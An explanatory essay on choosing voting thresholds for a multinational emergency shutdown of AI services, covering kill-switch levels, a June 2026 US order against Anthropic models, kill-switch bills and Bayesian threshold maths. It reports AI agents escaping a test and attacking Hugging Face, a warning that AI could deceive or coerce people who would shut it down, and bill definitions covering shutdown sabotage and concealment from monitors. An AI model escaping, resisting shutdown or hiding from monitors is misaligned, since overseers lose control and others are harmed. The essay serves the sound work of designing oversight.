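# Choosing the voting threshold for a multinational emergency shutdown of AI services

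## What an emergency shutdown vote decides

An emergency shutdown is an order that stops all or part of an AI service at short notice for a stated time. An AI service is an AI model that a provider runs on its own or rented computers and that users reach over a network. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Some developers also publish models as files that anyone can download and run on their own machines, and a shutdown order has little effect on those models.

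Governments that share the power to order an emergency shutdown of an AI service need a rule that sets who votes, how many must agree, whether any one of them can veto the order, and what happens to the service if the vote fails. No multinational body is known to have this power, so a drafter would have to borrow rules from bodies that make other urgent decisions together, such as the UN Security Council and central bank committees.

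An emergency shutdown rule is meant for events like the one described in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines (Perez, 2026). In July 2026, some 1,200 AI agents (programs that use a model to act on other computer systems) got out of an internal test at OpenAI and reached the open internet. Seven hundred of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's own defences stopped the attack before anyone there knew who was behind it, and OpenAI took another four days to work out that the agents were its own.

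### The levels at which a service can stop

"Kill switch" is the popular name for the machinery that carries out a shutdown order. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes it as a means of rapidly shutting down processes that an organisation believes are contributing to a harmful event. Refineries and chemical plants use such systems widely. A large AI service is harder to shut down because it runs across many computers, and there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios put it in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A shutdown has to take effect at one or more of several levels.

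The narrowest level is the user's account. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, offers a product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. Other customers need not notice. The next level up is the provider's interface, through which customers' software sends requests to the model. Here the provider can turn away one customer, one kind of request, or everybody.

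If the order applies to the model, the provider stops it from answering anyone. But Perez points out that instructions the model has already issued may still go through, and that an agent's program, which often sits on another firm's server, keeps running after the model stops responding. An order at any level leaves messages already sent and payments already placed as they are.

The remaining levels act on hardware, network connections and electricity. A data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building, and network firms can block one internet address or cut the links between many. Cutting a data centre's electricity is about as broad as a stop at one site can be, since it takes down everything that runs there, including the work of customers unconnected to the emergency. It is also less dependable than it sounds. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper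 on the United States, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found that on-site backup power had kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. They also concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly.

Chips may eventually allow finer control. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists chip kill switches among the controls a state could apply at data centres. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that chips should stop working unless they have an operating licence, which is a signed, time-limited permission.

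So a vote "to shut it down" settles very little by itself. Two governments could both vote yes while one has a single account in mind and the other a whole data centre. Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to establish four things before they give an order:

- where the incident comes from;
- which intervention, or combination of them, would halt it with the least disruption;
- who controls that intervention, and how to contact them;
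- how anyone will verify that the stop worked.

The motion should state the answers and an end date. If it requires something the provider cannot do, the shutdown can be far broader than the motion specifies. In June 2026, for example, the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew both from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

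### Who carries out the order

Governments would vote on a shutdown, but other parties would have to carry it out. Feldgoise and colleagues call the party with technical control at a given level the "intervention owner", and note that it may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Perez maps six points at which one could halt a running agent. The model provider typically controls the model and the servers on which it runs. The deployer, the firm that put the agent to work, controls the agent's connections to other tools, and either the deployer or a cloud company controls the server on which the agent's program runs. The chip maker or a regulator controls the chips, and a utility or the data centre controls the power supply. Public regulators cannot act at these points themselves, so in practice a shutdown order is an instruction to one or more firms.

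The order can fail at any firm in the chain. Colgan and colleagues note that a data-centre operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and that a court order against an unwilling one takes time. Blocking every network path to a site means reaching many private companies, and missing one path is a problem. Perez gives an older example of a response without any power to compel. When the Conficker worm began to spread between computers in November 2008, antivirus firms, domain registries and internet service providers formed a voluntary coalition to contain it. One participant later said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

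A multinational order would also be hard to enforce, because the firms behind one service may be subject to the laws of several countries. Member countries would need to have already passed laws requiring their own companies to comply. Even a unanimous vote would achieve little if the company running the data centre could legally ignore it.

### Why an order cannot reach downloaded models

Stopping a model can be easy when a provider runs every copy of it. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, on shutting a model down locally: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer calls a global shutdown "an almost impossible thing to do", and a large part of the reason is that models can be copied.

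A trained model is a set of files, and whoever has the files can run it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the size of the leading downloadable models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes a cluster of only a few. Once thousands of people have downloaded the files, a government has no provider it can order to shut the model down and no complete list of who holds copies. Holders also cannot prove that they have deleted their copies, which Barnett describes as an unsolved problem. The same problem applies to models that were never published, because a thief or the developer may have kept a copy.

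The dividing line is who runs the copy, which does not always match whether the model is published. If a hosting company downloads a published model and offers it to customers over the internet, it is running an AI service like any other, and an order can stop its copy while other copies keep running. Conversely, Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer licenses an unpublished model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it and runs it on rented machines. The developer has no operational control over the adapted version, so an order to stop it would have to name the firm or the data centre from which it rents.

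An emergency shutdown works only on services whose operators the members can identify and compel, whatever the voting rule. It works best before anyone outside the provider has the model's files. If a dangerous model is already on thousands of private machines, the choice between a threshold of five votes and one of nine hardly matters.

### Thresholds, quorums and blocking minorities

A member is a state, bloc or institution that holds a vote, and n is the number of members. The threshold, k, is the number of yes votes that an order needs. For example, "6 of 9" means k = 6 and n = 9. Only yes votes count towards the threshold, so abstaining or failing to answer has the same effect as voting no.

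A blocking minority is the smallest group that can stop an order by withholding its votes. If b members withhold their votes, at most n − b yes votes remain, and the order fails if n − b is less than k. A blocking minority therefore has n − k + 1 members. Under a 6-of-9 rule, that is four members, since withholding three votes still leaves the six needed, while withholding four leaves only five.

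| Threshold | Members who can order a shutdown | Members who can block one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row add up to ten, or n + 1 in general. Raising the threshold k by one vote therefore lowers the blocking minority by one, so no choice of k makes a shutdown both hard to order and hard to block.

A veto is the power of one named member to stop an order however the others vote. It makes an order harder to pass without changing the threshold. Under a threshold of 6 of 9, 84 different groups of six members could pass an order. If one member has a veto, only the 56 groups that include that member can. A threshold of 9 of 9 gives every member a veto.

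The quorum, often confused with the threshold, is the number of members who must take part for a vote to be valid, whichever way they vote. It can affect whether an order passes only if it is higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 6 of 9, for example, six yes votes already meet any quorum of six or fewer. With a quorum of eight, two members can defeat an order by staying away, although it would take four to defeat it by voting against.

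Three dangers pull the choice of threshold in different directions. A low threshold risks abuse by one actor. Under a 1-of-9 rule, a single government could halt a foreign rival's service for commercial or political reasons and call it an emergency. This would be a false shutdown, meaning an order with no emergency to justify it.

Paralysis is the inability to reach the threshold because members disagree, block or do not answer. It leads to a missed emergency, in which the harm is real but the shutdown order comes too late or not at all. Under a 9-of-9 threshold, one unreachable member is enough to cause paralysis.

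Capture means that someone else controls a member's vote, through payment, pressure, dependence or theft of the member's cryptographic signing key. The captor may want to bring about a shutdown order or prevent one. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable AI system could itself deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise shut it down.

### Who holds the power at present

Individual countries, California and the European Union currently set the binding rules on stopping AI, and the American bills now under discussion would also give the power to national authorities. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance and found binding requirements about stopping in seven: the EU's AI Act, a Californian statute, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and a Vietnamese law. The three international texts in the survey, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the G7's Hiroshima code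 of conduct and the OECD's AI principles, give no one a binding power to order a halt.

The EU comes closest to having a shutdown power that many countries share. Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act (2026), the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission makes the request without a vote by the member governments, and the measure concerns the EU's own market.

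Proposals for sharing the power more widely appear mostly in writing about chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review from April of twenty ways to control AI hardware, finds that the main objection to a power to disable chips remotely is political, because whoever holds it gains leverage over every country that uses the chips, and many states will not accept that. The obvious remedy is to require several independent jurisdictions to agree before anyone can disable anything. Ansari reports that researchers have proposed such arrangements as concepts but have not designed them in detail. The same is true of schemes that would require all or a majority of a set of governments to approve large training runs or chip licences. No prototype exists, and Ansari's list of open questions includes who should choose the governments that sign and what should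 happen when one of them does not respond.

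## One government acting alone: the June 2026 shutdown and the laws proposed since

The only known government order to take leading AI services offline worldwide needed a single signature. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night. The department lifted the order 18 days later, and US legislators have since proposed laws on who should have the power to order a shutdown.

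### From Thursday night to Friday night

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. A jailbreak is a technique for getting round a model's safeguards.

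The trouble began two days later with a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the hours that followed, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the exact time the letter arrived. All times are US Eastern.

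| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, night | Amazon tells officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5. At least five other companies also call that evening or the next morning. |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. |
| 1:00 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. |
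| 5:21 pm | The order arrives by letter. |
| About 10:00 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5. |

The government sent the letter nearly three hours after its own 90-minute deadline ran out at 2:30 pm. Once the letter arrived, the shutdown took less than five hours.

### A letter that needed one signature

The government acted through an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, can use such a letter to tell a company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. The bureau had previously used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed this letter, which required a licence before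 any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access.

It is doubtful that the law allows this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department took a rule about military-intelligence users from a few countries, such as Russia and China, and applied it to all foreign nationals. It is also unclear whether a person abroad who types a question into a model has received an export, since the model's files never leave the provider's servers. The bureau itself had classed cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes this argument. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the department's authority plausible, but notes that the House of Representatives felt it necessary in January to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access.

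The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for ordinary export licences, but the Commerce Department can legally issue an "is informed" letter without formal sign-off from them or anyone else in the government. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the June order had gone through no interagency review and that the rules required none (S&P Global, 2026). Several senior people did take part informally, including the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on one call that he was making a bad decision.

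### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, gave the government's account the next day. He said that a partner whom both sides trusted had found a jailbreak in Fable 5 that made a cyber weapon operable. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and it reluctantly imposed the export control when he refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of already using the technique, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Officials responded to the charge that they had singled out one company by saying that other models on the market were less capable than Mythos.

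Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the threat and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said the technique involved asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and that it found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. A source close to the company said the government had known about the release in advance and had not objected. Anthropic also said that nobody in the White House had raised Chinese access with it.

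Over the following two weeks, Anthropic reran the tests from Amazon's report using weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and several found the same vulnerabilities. The report contained one working demonstration of an attack, which every model Anthropic tried could reproduce, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert who was shown the report by the company, also thought the government's response was far out of line with the report.

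The same trick might still have unlocked something worse than what Amazon's researchers asked for. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi proposed testing this by taking unpatched code for which Mythos had built an attack that other models could not build, and seeing whether someone could use the technique to get the same attack out of Fable 5. The government has published no technical finding of its own. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later examined the safeguards from before and after the order and judged both extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, the June order was probably a false shutdown, or at least far wider than the danger justified. Classified evidence could change that judgement, and a foreign government asked to support such an order would want to see it.

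The Pentagon and Anthropic had also clashed earlier in the year, when the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the June order. The Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, publicly welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

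### Who lost access, and how it came back

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Mythos 5 had fewer users, but its loss may have done more damage. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that many allied governments were relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. The order also shut out the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Rozenshtein observed that restricting foreign staff might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

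A week earlier President Trump had signed a national security memorandum under which no company should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. Just Security notes that the US then made a company do to allied governments roughly what the memorandum was meant to prevent companies from doing to the US. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, concluded that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it.

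Lutnick restored access in two steps. On 26 June he wrote to Anthropic that it could supply Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

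By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, along with dedicated staff and computing power for testing. Some of this is sensible safety practice, but the company agreed to it while one official could keep its best products off the market for as long as he liked.

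### What a second signature would have changed

The effect of a second signature would have depended on whose it was. Hegseth would almost certainly have signed, so requiring the Defense Department's approval would have caused little delay and changed nothing. The State Department would have had more reason to hesitate, since it deals with the allies who were about to lose both models. A British signature would have been harder to get, because the British government could check Amazon's report against its own institute's test results and had hospitals and researchers using the service.

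An independent co-signer would probably have narrowed the order. Amazon's report concerned the safeguards on Fable 5. Mythos 5 was meant to work with fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 did not obviously justify taking Mythos 5 away from an allied agency looking for security holes. A co-signer seeing the draft for the first time might have asked about this, and about how Anthropic was supposed to tell foreigners from Americans within a few hours.

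The delay might have been short. Officials had Amazon's report on Thursday night and sent the letter late on Friday afternoon. A co-signer who received the report on Friday morning could have read it while officials argued with Anthropic, and the letter might still have gone out when it did. If the government had asked only after its deadline lapsed at 2:30 pm, the request would have reached London at 7:30 on Friday evening, and the order might have slipped to Saturday. Fable 5 had already been public for three days, so waiting overnight would have added perhaps half a day to the exposure. That could matter a great deal if a hostile group was already using the jailbreak, as officials reportedly suspected.

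A third signature would have offered another chance to catch a mistake, but it could also have delayed or blocked the shutdown if the signatory was asleep or opposed. It would have been most useful if the third signatory had its own technical staff. Three signatures from officials who had all heard the same verbal briefing would have been little better than one.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July. A press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. Lieu wants the federal government to have clear authority and a process for shutting down a rogue model.

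The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives the decision to one person, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can stop the order. The threshold is therefore one, with two advisers who have no vote. Before giving an order, the Secretary has to determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. The bill recognises four kinds:

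- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

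The bill sets an actual standard, which the June order lacked, and the standard is narrow enough that the order might not have met it. The government complained that people could trick Fable 5 into helping them. Nobody alleged that the model had hidden anything, resisted a shutdown or pursued a goal of its own, and Amazon's researchers found the flaw by testing. The Secretary could try to classify a jailbreak as loss of control, since the bill's examples include a system that alters its safety restrictions without authorisation, but that would strain the definition.

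The other incident behind the bill also fits its scope poorly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The bill also covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test could exempt a model in its first months on the market, although the Secretary could update the definitions by rule.

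An order may require anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown, as long as it is proportionate to the incident. The company must preserve the model's files and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify this and report to Congress. A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, who issued the order, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the petition fails. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Violations of the Act can cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day.

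The bill sets no end date for an order. If it had governed the June shutdown, the Secretary would have had to answer a petition by 19 June, a week after the order, but could have kept the models off after that until a court intervened. Companies also have 15 days to tell the department about a covered incident, which is slow for an emergency power.

As of late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to introduce it again.

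### Leaving the switch with companies, or having none

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would instead let companies decide when to shut down their models. It would require anyone selling an advanced model in the US to build in a kill switch. Under the act, Amodei's refusal to withdraw Fable 5 would have been final. The act also depends on the company knowing that something is wrong, and OpenAI at first did not know this in the Hugging Face attack.

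On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that the mandate would reach ordinary software throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy turned it down because another study could cause further delay. Stanciuc (2026) had reported the day before, in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that senators did not expect the bill or two other AI bills, from Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, to advance.

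Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported on 14 September that the British government has rejected calls for a kill switch altogether. The argument in Hale's headline is that a British switch would do nothing about superintelligent systems built in the US. This is largely right for services that run on American computers, because a British order can compel only the firms that British law reaches. The argument is weaker for data centres in Britain. There is also some tension between it and the events of June, when British users lost a service on the order of a government in which Britain had no say. If a national switch is useless to a country that hosts few of the leading services, that country has more to gain from a vote on a shared switch.

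In the meantime the Commerce Department still has the power it used in June. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

### Whether one person should decide

Rozenshtein mainly criticizes the June order for lacking a standard. He calls it a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts", and wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, similarly calls for a threshold stated in advance, written reasons, a way to contest the order and an independent check. A single secretary could follow all of those rules. Nine governments voting without a standard could each be answering a different question, such as whether the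 jailbreak worked or whether the company had cooperated enough.

So a defender of the single decider can accept Rozenshtein's criticism and still keep the rule. They can argue that an emergency needs someone who can act at once and who answers for the result. Alexander Hamilton made a version of this argument in 1788, when he defended having one American president instead of an executive council. He wrote that when several people share executive power, they can conceal one another's faults, and the public cannot tell whom to blame. Having a single decider also means fewer people see secret intelligence, which matters if the evidence comes from spying.

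The June order is poor evidence for the claim about accountability, because the public knew whom to blame but had no good way to judge whether he deserved it. The letter had one name on it but was secret until Bloomberg published it four days later. At the July hearing, held after the shutdown had ended, Kessler declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the order was issued. When members pressed him on the analysis behind the order, he said another part of the department was responsible for assessing models.

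The argument from speed is stronger, but the June shutdown does not show that a single signature was necessary, because the government took most of a day to decide. Some emergencies will move faster, and for those, one person could issue an order that soon lapses unless others confirm it.

Officials who can shut down a service are harder to hold accountable when it has users in many countries. Lutnick answers to a president whom Americans elect and to a Congress that can summon his officials. A British hospital that lost Fable 5 had no say over either. A multinational body that let one director order shutdowns would have the same problem unless every member had some say in choosing the director and could overrule or dismiss them.

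## Calculating a threshold from the costs of the two errors

A low threshold produces more false shutdowns, and a high one produces more missed emergencies. If a drafter can roughly estimate how often members misjudge the evidence and how much harm each kind of error does, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the threshold with the lowest expected harm. The calculation is short, but the estimates are hard to obtain.

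### What the calculation needs

Suppose someone asks the n members of a body to vote on stopping an AI service. Either a real emergency is under way or there is none, and each member looks at the evidence and votes. Besides n, the calculation has five inputs:

- t, the probability that a member votes yes when the emergency is real;
- f, the probability that a member votes yes when there is no emergency;
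- q, the probability, before anyone votes, that the emergency is real;
- M, the cost of a missed emergency;
- F, the cost of a false shutdown.

The votes carry information only if t is larger than f. M should be the harm that a shutdown would have prevented minus the harm the shutdown itself would have caused, because even a justified shutdown cuts off every user. M should not include harm that would continue despite a shutdown, for example because copies of the model are running elsewhere.

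The calculation also assumes that members err independently, so that one member's mistake does not make another's more likely. This assumption fails for allies who read the same intelligence report and for members controlled by the same captor.

### From a count of votes to an order

Suppose that j members vote yes and the other n − j vote no. If the emergency is real, the probability of exactly that pattern of votes is tʲ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ʲ. If there is no emergency, it is fʲ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʲ. Bayes' rule says that the odds of an emergency after the vote equal the odds before it, q/(1 − q), multiplied by the ratio of these two probabilities:

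odds of a real emergency = q/(1 − q) × (t/f)ʲ × ((1 − t)/(1 − f))ⁿ⁻ʲ

Ordering a shutdown risks the cost F if there is no emergency, and refusing one risks the cost M if there is. Ordering is at least as good as refusing when the probability of an emergency times M is at least the probability of no emergency times F. In terms of odds, that means the odds of a real emergency must be at least F/M. Putting the expression above in place of the odds, taking logarithms and collecting the terms in j gives

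j × ln(t(1 − f) / (f(1 − t))) ≥ ln((1 − q)F / (qM)) + n × ln((1 − f) / (1 − t))

The logarithm on the left is positive because t is larger than f, so dividing both sides by it does not reverse the inequality. The best threshold k is therefore the smallest whole number at least equal to

[ln((1 − q)F / (qM)) + n × ln((1 − f) / (1 − t))] / ln(t(1 − f) / (f(1 − t)))

If the result is above n, even a unanimous vote would not justify an order. If it is zero or less, the stakes are high enough that the body should stop the service without any yes votes.

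The prior probability and the two costs appear only in the first logarithm, where raising either q or M lowers the threshold. The threshold is therefore almost the same for an emergency that is ten times worse but ten times rarer. The second term grows with n because each no vote from a member who has looked at the evidence is evidence against an emergency.

### A body of nine

In the nine-member example, each member recognises 80% of real emergencies (t = 0.8) and raises a false alarm in 10% of quiet cases (f = 0.1), and 1% of votes concern a real emergency (q = 0.01). These are round numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured them.

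The odds of an emergency start at 1 to 99. Each yes vote multiplies them by 8 and each no vote divides them by 4.5, so changing one vote from no to yes multiplies them by 36. The probability of a real emergency is about 45% with five yes votes and four no votes, and about 97% with six and three. If both errors are equally harmful, the body should order a shutdown when an emergency is more likely than not, so the threshold should be six votes.

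The formula gives the same answer. With M = F, the numerator is ln 99 + 9 × ln 4.5, or about 18.13, and the denominator is ln 36, or about 3.58. The quotient is about 5.06, which rounds up to 6.

| Cost of a missed emergency | Value of the formula | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| M = F | 5.06 | 6 of 9 |
| M = 10F | 4.42 | 5 of 9 |
| M = 100F | 3.77 | 4 of 9 |
| M = 1,000F | 3.13 | 4 of 9 |
| M = 10,000F | 2.49 | 3 of 9 |

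The best threshold drops by one vote each time M/F rises by a factor of 36, so a tenfold rise is equivalent to only about two-thirds of a vote. Five of nine is the best rule for any M from about 1.2F to 45F, and four of nine is best from there to about 1,600F. Letting any one member order a shutdown is best only when a missed emergency costs more than about two million times as much as a false shutdown. Two governments whose estimates of M/F differ tenfold will want thresholds at most one vote apart.

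The next table gives the probability of each error at every threshold. The false-shutdown column applies to votes held when there is no emergency, and the missed-emergency column to votes held when there is one.

| Threshold | False shutdown | Missed emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61% | under 0.001% |
| 2 of 9 | 23% | 0.002% |
| 3 of 9 | 5.3% | 0.03% |
| 4 of 9 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 2.0% |
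| 6 of 9 | 0.006% | 8.6% |
| 7 of 9 | under 0.001% | 26% |
| 8 of 9 | under 0.001% | 56% |
| 9 of 9 | under 0.001% | 87% |

Under 4 of 9, nearly half of all shutdown orders would be mistakes, compared with about one in twelve under 5 of 9. The false shutdown rate for 4 of 9 is 0.8%, and 99 votes in 100 take place when there is no emergency, so a hundred votes would produce, on average, 0.8 false shutdowns and almost exactly one real one. If M really is 100F, accepting that many mistakes is the right choice, though the governments whose companies were wrongly shut down might disagree.

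### Why any one member should not be able to act alone

Under a 1-of-9 rule, the body wrongly stops a service in 61% of quiet cases, although each member is wrong in only 10% of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, on geoengineering, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead because it alone thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

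In the mathematical version, several agents each estimate the value of an initiative with some random error, and an agent acts if its own estimate is positive. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single agent would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 79% with nine, even though none of them is selfish or biased. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is likely to be further from the truth when there are more agents. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize.

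The curse also works in reverse when any one agent can spoil a joint action, and Bostrom and colleagues cite UN Security Council vetoes as a frequent case. The nine-member body has this problem under the 9-of-9 rule, where it misses 87% of emergencies.

The agents could solve the problem themselves by holding back. In one version of the model, the best policy with two agents is to act only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and with four agents only if it exceeds 1. But every agent has to know how many others can also act and trust them to hold back too. A voting threshold does not require that trust. In a simulation with five agents, a majority vote came close to the result that all-knowing agents would achieve.

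Giving the power to one named agent also removes the curse, but that agent can still make mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this approach with the deliberately silly rule that the tallest person decides. In the nine-member example, a single named member would order a false shutdown in 10% of quiet cases and miss 20% of emergencies. That is far better than letting any of the nine act, which gives false shutdowns in 61% of quiet cases, but far worse than requiring 4 of 9 votes, which keeps both errors below 1%. The June 2026 order came from a single named authority. If nine governments had each held the Commerce Department's power over the same service, the chance that at least one would use it wrongly would have been much higher.

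Bostrom and colleagues raise the best-known objection to their own argument, which is that a lot of progress came from people who acted when most of their peers would have told them not to. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this concession as a reason to reject their argument. The objection may have force for whistleblowers and inventors, but it carries little weight for shutdown orders, because Ellsberg defied an authority, whereas a government that orders a shutdown is using its authority to stop what other people are doing.

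### Why a majority usually does better than its members

Condorcet proved the jury theorem in 1785. As *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) states it, each voter receives a signal about which of two options is better, and the signal is right more than half the time. Under majority rule, the group's chance of choosing correctly rises toward certainty as the number of voters grows. A majority of nine voters is right 73% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, and 98% of the time if each is right 80% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse the obverse of this theorem, because as a group grows, the average of its estimates gets closer to the truth while the highest estimate gets further from it.

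The theorem assumes that voters are equally good at recognising both situations, but members voting on a shutdown may not be. *Is Diversity in Capabilities Desirable When Adding Decision Makers?* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 2016) gives the example of cancer tests that are more reliable for sick patients than for healthy ones. Cautious governments could easily err the other way and be less reliable in emergencies than in quiet cases. Suppose each member recognises only 40% of real emergencies but raises a false alarm in just 5% of quiet cases. Averaged over the two situations, a member is right 67.5% of the time, which is more than half. Yet a majority vote of nine such members would miss 73% of emergencies, while a single member would miss 60%.

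The remedy is to lower the threshold. With these members and M = 10F, the formula gives a threshold of 3 votes out of 9, which misses 23% of emergencies and produces a false shutdown in less than 1% of quiet cases. So a simple majority is not inherently neutral, and a body whose members hesitate to shut services down needs a threshold below half.

### Where the formula comes from

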